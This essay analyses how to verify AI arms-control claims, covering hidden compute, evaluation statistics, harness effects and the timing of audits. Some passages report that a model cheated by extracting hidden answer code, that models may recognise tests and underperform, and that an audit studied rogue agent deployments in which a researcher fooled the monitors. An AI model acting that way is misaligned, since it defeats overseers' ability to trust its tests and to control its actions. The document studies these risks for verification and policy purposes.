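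Epoch AI's figures offer a rough check on Plan A's estimate. If smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents and the public allegations cover nearly 300,000, the unnoticed remainder is about 1.7% of the world's compute, slightly more than the top of Plan A's range. The two estimates can both be right, because smugglers had over two years instead of one and faced weaker enforcement than Plan A envisages. But the lower half of Plan A's range depends on export enforcement becoming much better than it was in 2025, before any deal requires it.

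Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team, is more confident. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize, he argues that verification is feasible because about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centers that governments could declare. That figure reflects where companies put chips when they have no reason to hide them, so it is weaker evidence about chips a government would set aside on purpose.

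### What a small share could do

How much 0.1% or 1.4% matters depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. Plan A is meant to stop either side from secretly racing ahead to superintelligence. In its scenario, there are about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and half are used for AI research. In the branch where China cheats, the hidden project has about 500,000, or 0.5% of what the open projects use for research.

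Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* cites the team's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times as fast. If that relationship holds over a wider range, a hidden project with a two-hundredth of the open projects' compute would be about 40 times slower. It would need ten years for an explosion that took the open projects three months. According to *Introducing Plan A*, even a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade.

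The AI Futures Project therefore gives the covert project less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, and concludes that China would not find it worthwhile. A reader of the group's blog objects that China might gain anyway, because the deal slows the United States down whether or not the covert project succeeds. This is a good objection, because a low chance of winning doesn't imply a low chance of cheating and so can't justify a low starting estimate *p*. The deterrent has to come from what China would lose if someone found the project.

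A hidden project can also make up for having few chips by using better algorithms, including copied ones. Plan A tries to limit this by raising capabilities mainly through more chips at declared sites while slowing algorithmic progress, since a secret project can copy ideas but not hardware. Forethought points out that under this plan, the legal data centers would hold so much compute by the 2030s that one project could misuse them to reach superintelligence within a week. Checks at declared sites matter more against that threat than finding the last hidden chips.

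A hidden share of compute that is too small to win a race is still more than enough to break an agreement that forbids training runs above a fixed size, as in the 90-day example. In Plan A's world, 0.1% of global compute is 200,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of their maximum speed, they could repeat DeepSeek-R1's training run in 14 hours. They could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, in less than five months. With 1.4% of global compute, that larger run would take ten days.

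Compute for a modest violation is also much easier to hide than compute for a large one. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about 500 megawatts, as much as a power station produces, although newer chips need less. Analysts have a fair chance of noticing that much power use. A state could power 10,000 H100-equivalents at an ordinary industrial site and use them to finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. Coverage might then be 95% for the large project and 30% for the small one. If a government initially put the chance of a violation at 20%, its estimate would not fall below 1.2% for the large project or 15% for the small one, however long it went without finding evidence.

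Inspectors can raise coverage of small sites only with evidence that doesn't depend on a site's size. For example, they can trace each chip from the factory through sales and shipping records, or use informants, since even a small project needs engineers. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute, which would work without the inspected party's cooperation. Each source adds coverage only if it can reveal sites the others would miss. If tracing covers 80% of hiding places and informants could expose half of the rest, together they cover 90%. If informants know only about chips that tracing would have found anyway, coverage stays at 80%, and finding nothing through both sources is hardly stronger evidence in the long run than finding nothing through one.

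## Capability claims and why more tests do not simply add up

An AI model can fail a test of something it is able to do, just as inspectors can miss a hidden data center by looking in the wrong places. If a model breaks into a practice network once, evaluators know that it can, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with the prompts, tools, training and computing budget they gave it. Elicitation is the work of bringing out what a model can do, and when it is weak, a capable model can look harmless.

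The developer in the first section's example claimed that its model could not attack a power grid without expert help. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run roughly this kind of test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a practice network centered on industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily show a lack of skill with industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the network's ordinary IT sections. A month later, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

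The newer version may have gained the skill, so the April result could have been accurate for the version AISI tested. But a government that took that result to mean "Mythos Preview cannot attack industrial systems" would have been wrong within weeks.

### What repeated failures show

Failures do become more informative when evaluators repeat the test. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It then fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures, evaluators set this probability to 5%:

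(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* failures and no success, evaluators can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/*n*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The table gives the exact limits, which are slightly lower than the rule's when *n* is small.

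| Failures in a row | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Upper limit at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 37% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.15% |

The arithmetic is the same as for sampling chips. Whether a 1% limit is reassuring depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 300 test runs have a 74% chance of showing no successes. An attacker who can make 3,000 attempts without getting caught has a 95% chance of at least one success.

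Drug regulators have long used the rule of three for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can make an unobserved side effect seem more common than it is, because 3/*n* is an upper limit, not an estimate. The rule can also make a side effect seem rarer than it is, because it assumes that researchers would have noticed any case that occurred. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, explain that studies using checklists or active monitoring record substantially more side effects than studies with less focused methods. They advise reviewers to ask how rigorously each study looked for them. The same question applies to elicitation in AI tests, because the rule of three doesn't measure how rigorously a test tried to elicit a capability.

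### When 300 runs are worth ten

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose evaluators run each of ten tasks 30 times and the model never succeeds. If a model that fails a task once will always fail it, the evaluators have ten independent results instead of 300. They can then say with 95% confidence only that the model would solve fewer than 26% of similar tasks.

Most cases lie between these extremes. If each task is run *m* times and runs of the same task have a correlation of ρ, then *n* total runs give about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent runs. At a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and the upper limit is about 14%. Another 1,000 runs of the same ten tasks would raise the equivalent number only to about 20, so evaluators need new tasks to learn much more.

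Hard tasks are scarce, though. AISI estimates that only six of its cyber tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. The reasoning behind the rule of three applies to successes as well as failures, so solving six out of six gives 95% confidence only that the model would solve at least 61% of such tasks. This bound also assumes that the six are a random sample of long cyber tasks. AISI acknowledges that a larger set could contain long tasks that are harder or easier for models.

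Weak elicitation can make every run fail for the same reason. Elicitation includes the token budget, which limits how many fragments of text a model can read and write as it works. AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its practice networks. The model was still making more progress with each increase in budget at that limit, and AISI expects it would have gone further with a larger one. Another 100 attempts with the same budget would not show how much further it could have gone.

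Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. In its review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, observed that the model reasoned substantially about the evaluation environment. A model that deliberately underperforms whenever it recognizes a test would give the same misleading result every time. When METR tested the earlier GPT-5, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this review helped it decide that GPT-5 was probably not holding back. The check works only while models write out their real reasoning. METR warns that it could become more worried if future models show far fewer signs of misbehavior, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

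Repeating tests can achieve only so much when the same cause could make all of them miss a skill, much as a search for hidden sites is limited by how much it covers. Suppose evaluators think there is an even chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and a 20% chance that, if it does, none of their tests would bring it out. However many tests the model fails, they should still put the chance that it has the skill at 17%.

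### Three successes in ten attempts

Even when evaluators see successes, a few attempts give only a rough success rate. AISI's other practice network, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. In May, the newer checkpoint completed it in six of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three.

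The exact 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and about 26% to 88% for six in ten. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The apparent doubling is therefore weak evidence of improvement. The newer version's success at Cooling Tower, which the earlier one could not complete, is better evidence.

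AISI's first success was enough to refute a claim that the model cannot complete the attack at all, but ten attempts could easily have produced no successes. At a true success rate of 7%, the bottom of the first interval, a model would fail all ten attempts 48% of the time. More attempts would help. If a model succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts, the interval would narrow to between 21% and 40%, but at 100 million tokens per attempt, that test would use up to ten billion tokens.

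Evaluators can learn more from each attempt by recording how far the model gets. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. If a model reached step 31 in all ten attempts, "no success in ten" would be true but seriously misleading, because a person with modest skills might be able to supply the last step.

Success on a test is also limited evidence. AISI's practice networks had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, but says it can't be sure whether the model could break into well-defended ones.

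### The software around the model

A model usually takes a test through a program called a harness, which gives the model its task, passes on its actions and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. Changing the harness can alter a score far more than repeating the test.

The nonprofit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players must work out for themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed. The table shows some of the results at different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

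| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The model did better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. If ARC Prize had used only the Standard harness, more runs would have measured the 62.7% more precisely, but they would not have shown that the model could score higher with a different harness.

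OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

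OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for a higher score. A company that wants to certify its model as harmless has the opposite incentive, and can leave inspectors with a generic harness. Inspectors should therefore be suspicious of any low score they obtained without the settings the company uses in its own products.

ARC Prize defends using both harnesses because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with tools made for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces the spread of a comparison that mixed the two, setting Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and admits that the outlet's own coverage had repeated it. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. A model's higher score is the relevant one for a claim that it lacks a capability.

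Extra time therefore helps inspectors less predictably in capability testing than in random sampling. They may spend two months confirming a low score and then triple it in an afternoon by changing two settings. When the audit window ends, they can't tell whether another week of testing would have led to a similar discovery.

### When the model cheats

METR had a different problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. The tests measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

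| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The second estimate lies outside the 95% interval of the first. That interval reflects uncertainty about the results under one counting rule, not the possibility that the rule was wrong for the purpose. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative to evaluators, which is why the middle row is so uncertain.

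The right counting rule depends on the claim. If a developer claims that its model can't complete a week of engineering work, a stolen answer doesn't prove the claim false, but if the claim is that the model can't break into protected systems, the theft is evidence against it. An agreement would have to specify the counting rule before the test, because otherwise either side could choose the rule it prefers afterward.

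METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model was not significantly more capable than its best competitors and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The judgment may well be sound, but METR did not make it by meeting a 95% target.

### A trial of last summer's models

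Some capability claims concern what people can do with a model's help, and evaluators can test these claims only on people. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks, from June 26 to August 22, 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modeled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

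The trial mainly measured how many people finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference is not statistically significant, but the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

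Other results suggest that the models helped a little. More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, and on average they did so about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also fitted a statistical model that pooled the tasks. It estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

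Participants in the study got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells from the models, but for another task the models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The result therefore reflects what novices could elicit from the models, and people who knew how to question the models and check the answers might have got more.

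The trial would have needed many more people, about 250 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with a 5% false-alarm rate. Running it in a laboratory that handles 153 people at a time would have taken at least 26 weeks.

Even the shorter trial took long enough for newer models to appear. Hong and colleagues published their results on February 18, 2026, 180 days after the last session. That month, Anthropic issued a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model that nobody in the trial had used. Hong and colleagues limit their conclusion to mid-2025 models. An inspectorate with the same evidence could have verified a claim about those models, but by then governments would have been asking about newer ones.

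### METR's audits inside the companies

Inspectors can avoid part of this delay by studying unreleased models inside the companies that make them. METR did so for its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026 and appeared on May 19. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how their staff used the models.

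METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examines whether AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, could start a "rogue deployment" inside a company, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR combined six benchmarks with eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. It also collected incidents in which agents had deceived users or exceeded their instructions. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving model and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning.

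METR concluded that agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a very small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. The summary qualifies these findings by the size of the violation and how hard the company is looking, rather than with percentages. This is more useful to a government than "95% safe" would be.

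METR could not rule out the small deployment, and it expected more robust ones to become substantially more plausible within months. Part of the case also rested on METR knowing of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios. This is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed, and METR found that the companies' monitoring varied in quality. In its later report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR added that the usual pre-release tests cannot show whether models are merely getting better at evading monitors. Evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to check that.

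METR's next audit lasted close to the 90 days in the treaty example. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its report a week later. The audit examined how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, they were improving 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But METR warned that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the gain, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

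METR's confidence did not grow steadily on every question during its eleven weeks of access. It saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months but had no confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the audit. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models Anthropic had built over the previous six months, the last of which finished training in September or October, during METR's audit.

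Outsiders can't easily check the result either. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts but accepted that they make METR's work harder to verify.

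### What a capability target can state

An agreement can still set a target for capability tests if it describes the test along with the percentage. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble those in its test set. This wording makes clear how much effort went into the test, which tasks the result covers and how reliably the model performs them.

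The effort put into testing a model should match the resources of the attackers the agreement is meant to guard against. AISI keeps its budget low so that it can compare models over several years, and says that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. An agreement meant to stop attacks by a criminal group could set the budget to match the tokens, staff and extra model training such a group might have. A budget to represent a hostile state would be far larger, and inspectors might be unable to match it.

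The agreement should also specify how inspectors choose the tasks, how many of them are independent and whether cheating counts as success.

A margin is necessary because someone may find better elicitation after the test. Suppose an agreement limits a model's time horizon to eight hours and requires the whole 95% interval to lie below that limit. In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so that model would have passed. GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed, because its interval reaches 40 hours even when every cheating attempt counts as a failure. Changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the puzzle games, so a model that passes narrowly with a generic harness could exceed the limit with better elicitation.

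METR has also expressed a margin in words. It found that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain risks, so it could then treat GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a small step within that margin. A finding without such a margin applies only to the exact version tested.

Inspectors also need a way to say that a developer has not proved its case. Anthropic's February risk report argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that it did not adequately support this conclusion. That is different from finding the model dangerous, and a treaty that allows only "verified" or "violated" could not record it.

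For the power-grid claim, a finding might then read: "Given 100 million tokens per attempt, the developer's own harness and 20 weeks of specialists' time, the model completed none of 60 independently written tasks, all one step easier than the attack." The numbers are invented. If the 60 tasks are a fair sample of their kind, inspectors could use the rule of three to say with 95% confidence that the model would complete fewer than 5% of such tasks under the same conditions.

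## How long a window should be and how long a finding lasts

A finding like the one proposed for the power-grid claim describes one version of a model under stated conditions, and it starts to go out of date when the tests end. A finding about a training run can stay true forever but come too late to prevent any harm. An agreement therefore has to allow for two periods. The completion time, which runs from the start of a violation until nobody can undo it, determines how soon inspectors must look. The validity period, during which others can rely on a finding, determines how soon they must look again.

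### Checking before a run is finished

A training run's duration is its total FLOP divided by the combined speed of the chips working on it. The table uses the same assumed speed as the compute balance, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip.

| Size of run | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
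| 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |

A cheat can start a run just after a check. The run then continues until the next check, while inspectors analyze their evidence and while governments respond. To stop it before it finishes, all three delays have to fit:

Checking interval + analysis time + response time < completion time

Suppose analysis takes one week and the response takes two. Inspectors then have to check about once a week to stop a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips. If the state has 10,000 chips, they can wait almost nine months between checks. If it has a million, the run ends 18 days before the response takes effect, even if inspectors start their analysis the moment the run begins.

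These intervals assume that a single check always finds the run. If each check has a 50% chance, inspectors need five for a more than 95% chance of finding the run, so five intervals have to fit into the time previously allowed for one. The longest allowable interval falls from 268 days to 54 for 10,000 chips, and from eight days to 38 hours for 100,000.

Now suppose inspectors work in successive 90-day audits and analyze the evidence only at the end of each. With the same three weeks for analysis and response, they can stop only runs that take more than 111 days. That covers three of the nine cases in the table. A state with more than about 26,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP before anyone stopped it. But inspectors can check evidence more often than once per audit. Even with 90 days to write a report, they can read the electricity meters every morning and raise an alarm in the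 first week.

Stopping a run on its last day would achieve little, because the developer keeps the checkpoint from the day before, which is nearly as good as the finished model. If governments want to stop a 29-day run by the halfway point, all three delays have to fit into about 14 days, which is less than the three weeks assumed for analysis and response alone.

The calculation also has to count the chips at every site that could take part. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state hiding a forbidden run might spread it over many data centers with, say, 5,000 chips each. One such site would need 19 months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, but twenty could finish in 29 days, or somewhat longer if the connections between them slowed the work. If inspectors chose the interval by looking at one site at a time, it would be far too long.

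If no interval is short enough, negotiators can agree on the response beforehand, so that an alarm leads to a shutdown within hours. They can also slow the violation by requiring the slow connections between groups of chips that Scher and Thiergart suggest. This would work as long as the inspected party could not restore the fast connections unnoticed.

The irreversible step is different for the other claims. A company can truck chips out of a declared site overnight, but it still has to train a model on them, which gives inspectors more time. A hidden data center takes time to build and equip before any run can start. For a capability claim, the irreversible step may be the release or theft of the model's weights. Copying the weights takes so little time that no later check can prevent the harm, so evaluators have to finish before the release.

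### A limit that catches less each year

The IAEA's estimates of how long it takes to make bomb parts were the same in 2022 as in 2001. Completion times for AI are unlikely to stay the same for that long, because on the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

If that trend continues, a model that takes 289 days to train on 10,000 chips today could be matched by one that takes 96 days on the same number of chips a year from now, and 32 days two years from now. Allowing three weeks for analysis and response, the longest safe interval between checks would fall from 268 days to 75, then to 11. Checks every 90 days would be too infrequent after about ten months, and after two years and five months no interval would be short enough. Faster chips would make both happen sooner.

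A fixed FLOP limit weakens at the same rate. After a year, a developer could use about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a capability that had required 10²⁶. To keep the protection constant, negotiators would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year or define it in "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in training methods. Effective compute follows progress more closely, but the parties would have to agree on the size of each improvement.

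### What makes a finding expire

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists reasons to revisit a judgment that a model's risks are acceptable, including further training after the main run, access to more tools, and more computing power when the model is in use. The last two don't change the model's weights, so a model can pass a test in January and become dangerous by June even if its weights stay the same.

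The list also includes events unrelated to the developer's decisions, such as the discovery of a better way to test models or a serious incident caused by a similar model. A finding that relied on the old test, or on the absence of incidents, then needs review.

Researchers can estimate how fast capability has grown across successive models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, found that the best models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's plot as it stood before a November 2026 update. The difference between seven months and four matters more the longer a finding has to last.

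| Age of finding | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |

At the faster rate, growth over a yearly audit window is eightfold. This growth comes mostly from new models replacing old ones, so it applies to claims about all of a company's models, such as "none of our models can do this". A finding about one frozen version should last longer, at least until someone gives that version better tools or a larger budget.

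With such a rate, inspectors can convert a safety margin into a validity period:

Validity period = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ upper end of the measured interval)

The upper end of METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 5 hours 50 minutes. If that model was the company's best, a pass under the invented limit of an eight-hour time horizon would last 3.2 months at the slower rate and 1.8 months at the faster one. At the faster rate, a 90-day audit that measured the model on its first day would report after its finding had expired. For a pass to last a year at that rate, the upper end of the interval would have to be below one hour.

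### Disputes about the rate

Both rates come from tests that computers can mostly grade. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that real work is messier. He cites OpenAI's internal data on the length of research tasks that models complete 80% of the time. From June to October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR's November update supports part of this objection. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

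A finding that a model cannot do original research may therefore last longer than the table suggests. Extending this to cyberattacks would be risky, because a program can usually check whether a break-in worked, much as it can check code. Models' skill also varies widely between fields. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software tasks. An agreement would therefore do better with a separate validity period for each dangerous capability than with a single period for all of AI.

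The meaning of "eightfold" is also disputed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so the criticism affects older models more than the ones an agreement would now cover.

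Measurements are least reliable for the newest models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to only 31. Errors in estimating how long tasks take humans also tend to make the best models look better than they are. In March, METR (2026) thought that correcting for this might lower those models' time horizons by about 30%, but considered anything from no change to a 60% reduction possible. At the faster rate, 30% is two months of progress. METR has since added longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

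Negotiators would be unwise to write any of these doubling times into a treaty. They could instead let the inspectorate revise the doubling time each year and use the shorter estimate when in doubt. Retesting too early wastes some money and staff time, but that is less harmful than leaving governments to rely on an expired finding.

### Intervals in current rules

Laws and company policies already combine fixed dates with events. Illinois enacted the first US state law requiring independent audits of the largest AI developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York requires them. Anthropic's voluntary policy sets its own schedule.

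| Rules | Fixed intervals | Events that require a new assessment or report |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Audit and review of safety framework every year | New or substantially modified model |
| EU code | Report on the most capable models every six months; framework assessment every 12 | Material change to the model, its tools or its computing power; serious incident; better tests |
| Anthropic's policy | Risk report every three to six months; outside review of procedures about once a year | Significantly more capable public model; internal model with significantly greater risks |

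The Illinois audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. They cover compliance with the law and the company's internal controls, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, so the auditor doesn't have to measure what a model can do. A finding that a company follows its procedures can reasonably last longer than a test score, but it provides less information about the model the company releases a month later. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to determine whether the company has "substantially complied" and doesn't set an audit window or a percentage.

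The same text requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in imminent danger. It also calls for a summary of risks from models used inside the company every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting training into stages. However, a training method that uses less compute could keep an equally capable model below the threshold.

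The EU code ties its deadlines more closely to the harm. Companies have two days to report that their model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, and ten days for a death. If a company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change. For other changes, the only deadline for an update is "a reasonable amount of time".

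Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires each risk report to describe the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. If the next report comes six months later, the published assessment will be up to seven months old by then, long enough for time horizons to more than triple at the faster rate. The rules for off-cycle reports reduce this gap by giving Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed. When outside reviewers examine a risk report, Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. This is effectively an audit window, but it has no confidence target.

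The main difficulty with short intervals is that they can lead to rushed tests, as happened under an earlier version of this policy. Anthropic (2026) recounts that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline because staff were improving the elicitation. Even so, some tests lacked basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing. Version 3 introduced the current reports in February 2026. Missing a deadline by three days to improve a test is probably the right choice, but under a treaty it could be a breach.

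The policy had called for evaluations with a safety margin covering a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic conceded in the 2024 review that its methods could not predict that far ahead with confidence. Without such predictions, a validity period is based on past trends.

### Can an event replace a date?

Each kind of trigger has a weakness. A new checkpoint is easy to define, but developers save many during one run, and most differ little from the one before. A jump in capability is closest to what governments worry about, but it is hard to measure for the best models. An incident works as a trigger only after something has gone wrong.

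Scheduling tests by increases in compute has a clear advantage over scheduling them by date, because the tests come sooner on a faster cluster. An earlier draft of the EU code suggested reassessing a model at every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute, according to Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"*. If inspectors counted ordinary operations instead and tested a 29-day run at every doubling, the last test before the end would come after about 14 days. In a run on a million chips, it would come after a day and a half. The article objects that bringing out a model's capabilities now takes significant time and computing power, so developers might have to pause training at each step or continue before the results were in.

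Companies can also dispute whether a trigger has occurred. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is automating research. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup, 1.9, falls just short, but the interval around it includes 2. The company's earlier figure was 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's is higher because it included unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the threshold "has already been crossed". But the policy also compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, which leaves room for disagreement, and Anthropic itself decides whether a model has reached the threshold. If a model has, and a risk report on that model is heavily redacted, the company must submit the report to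 outside review.

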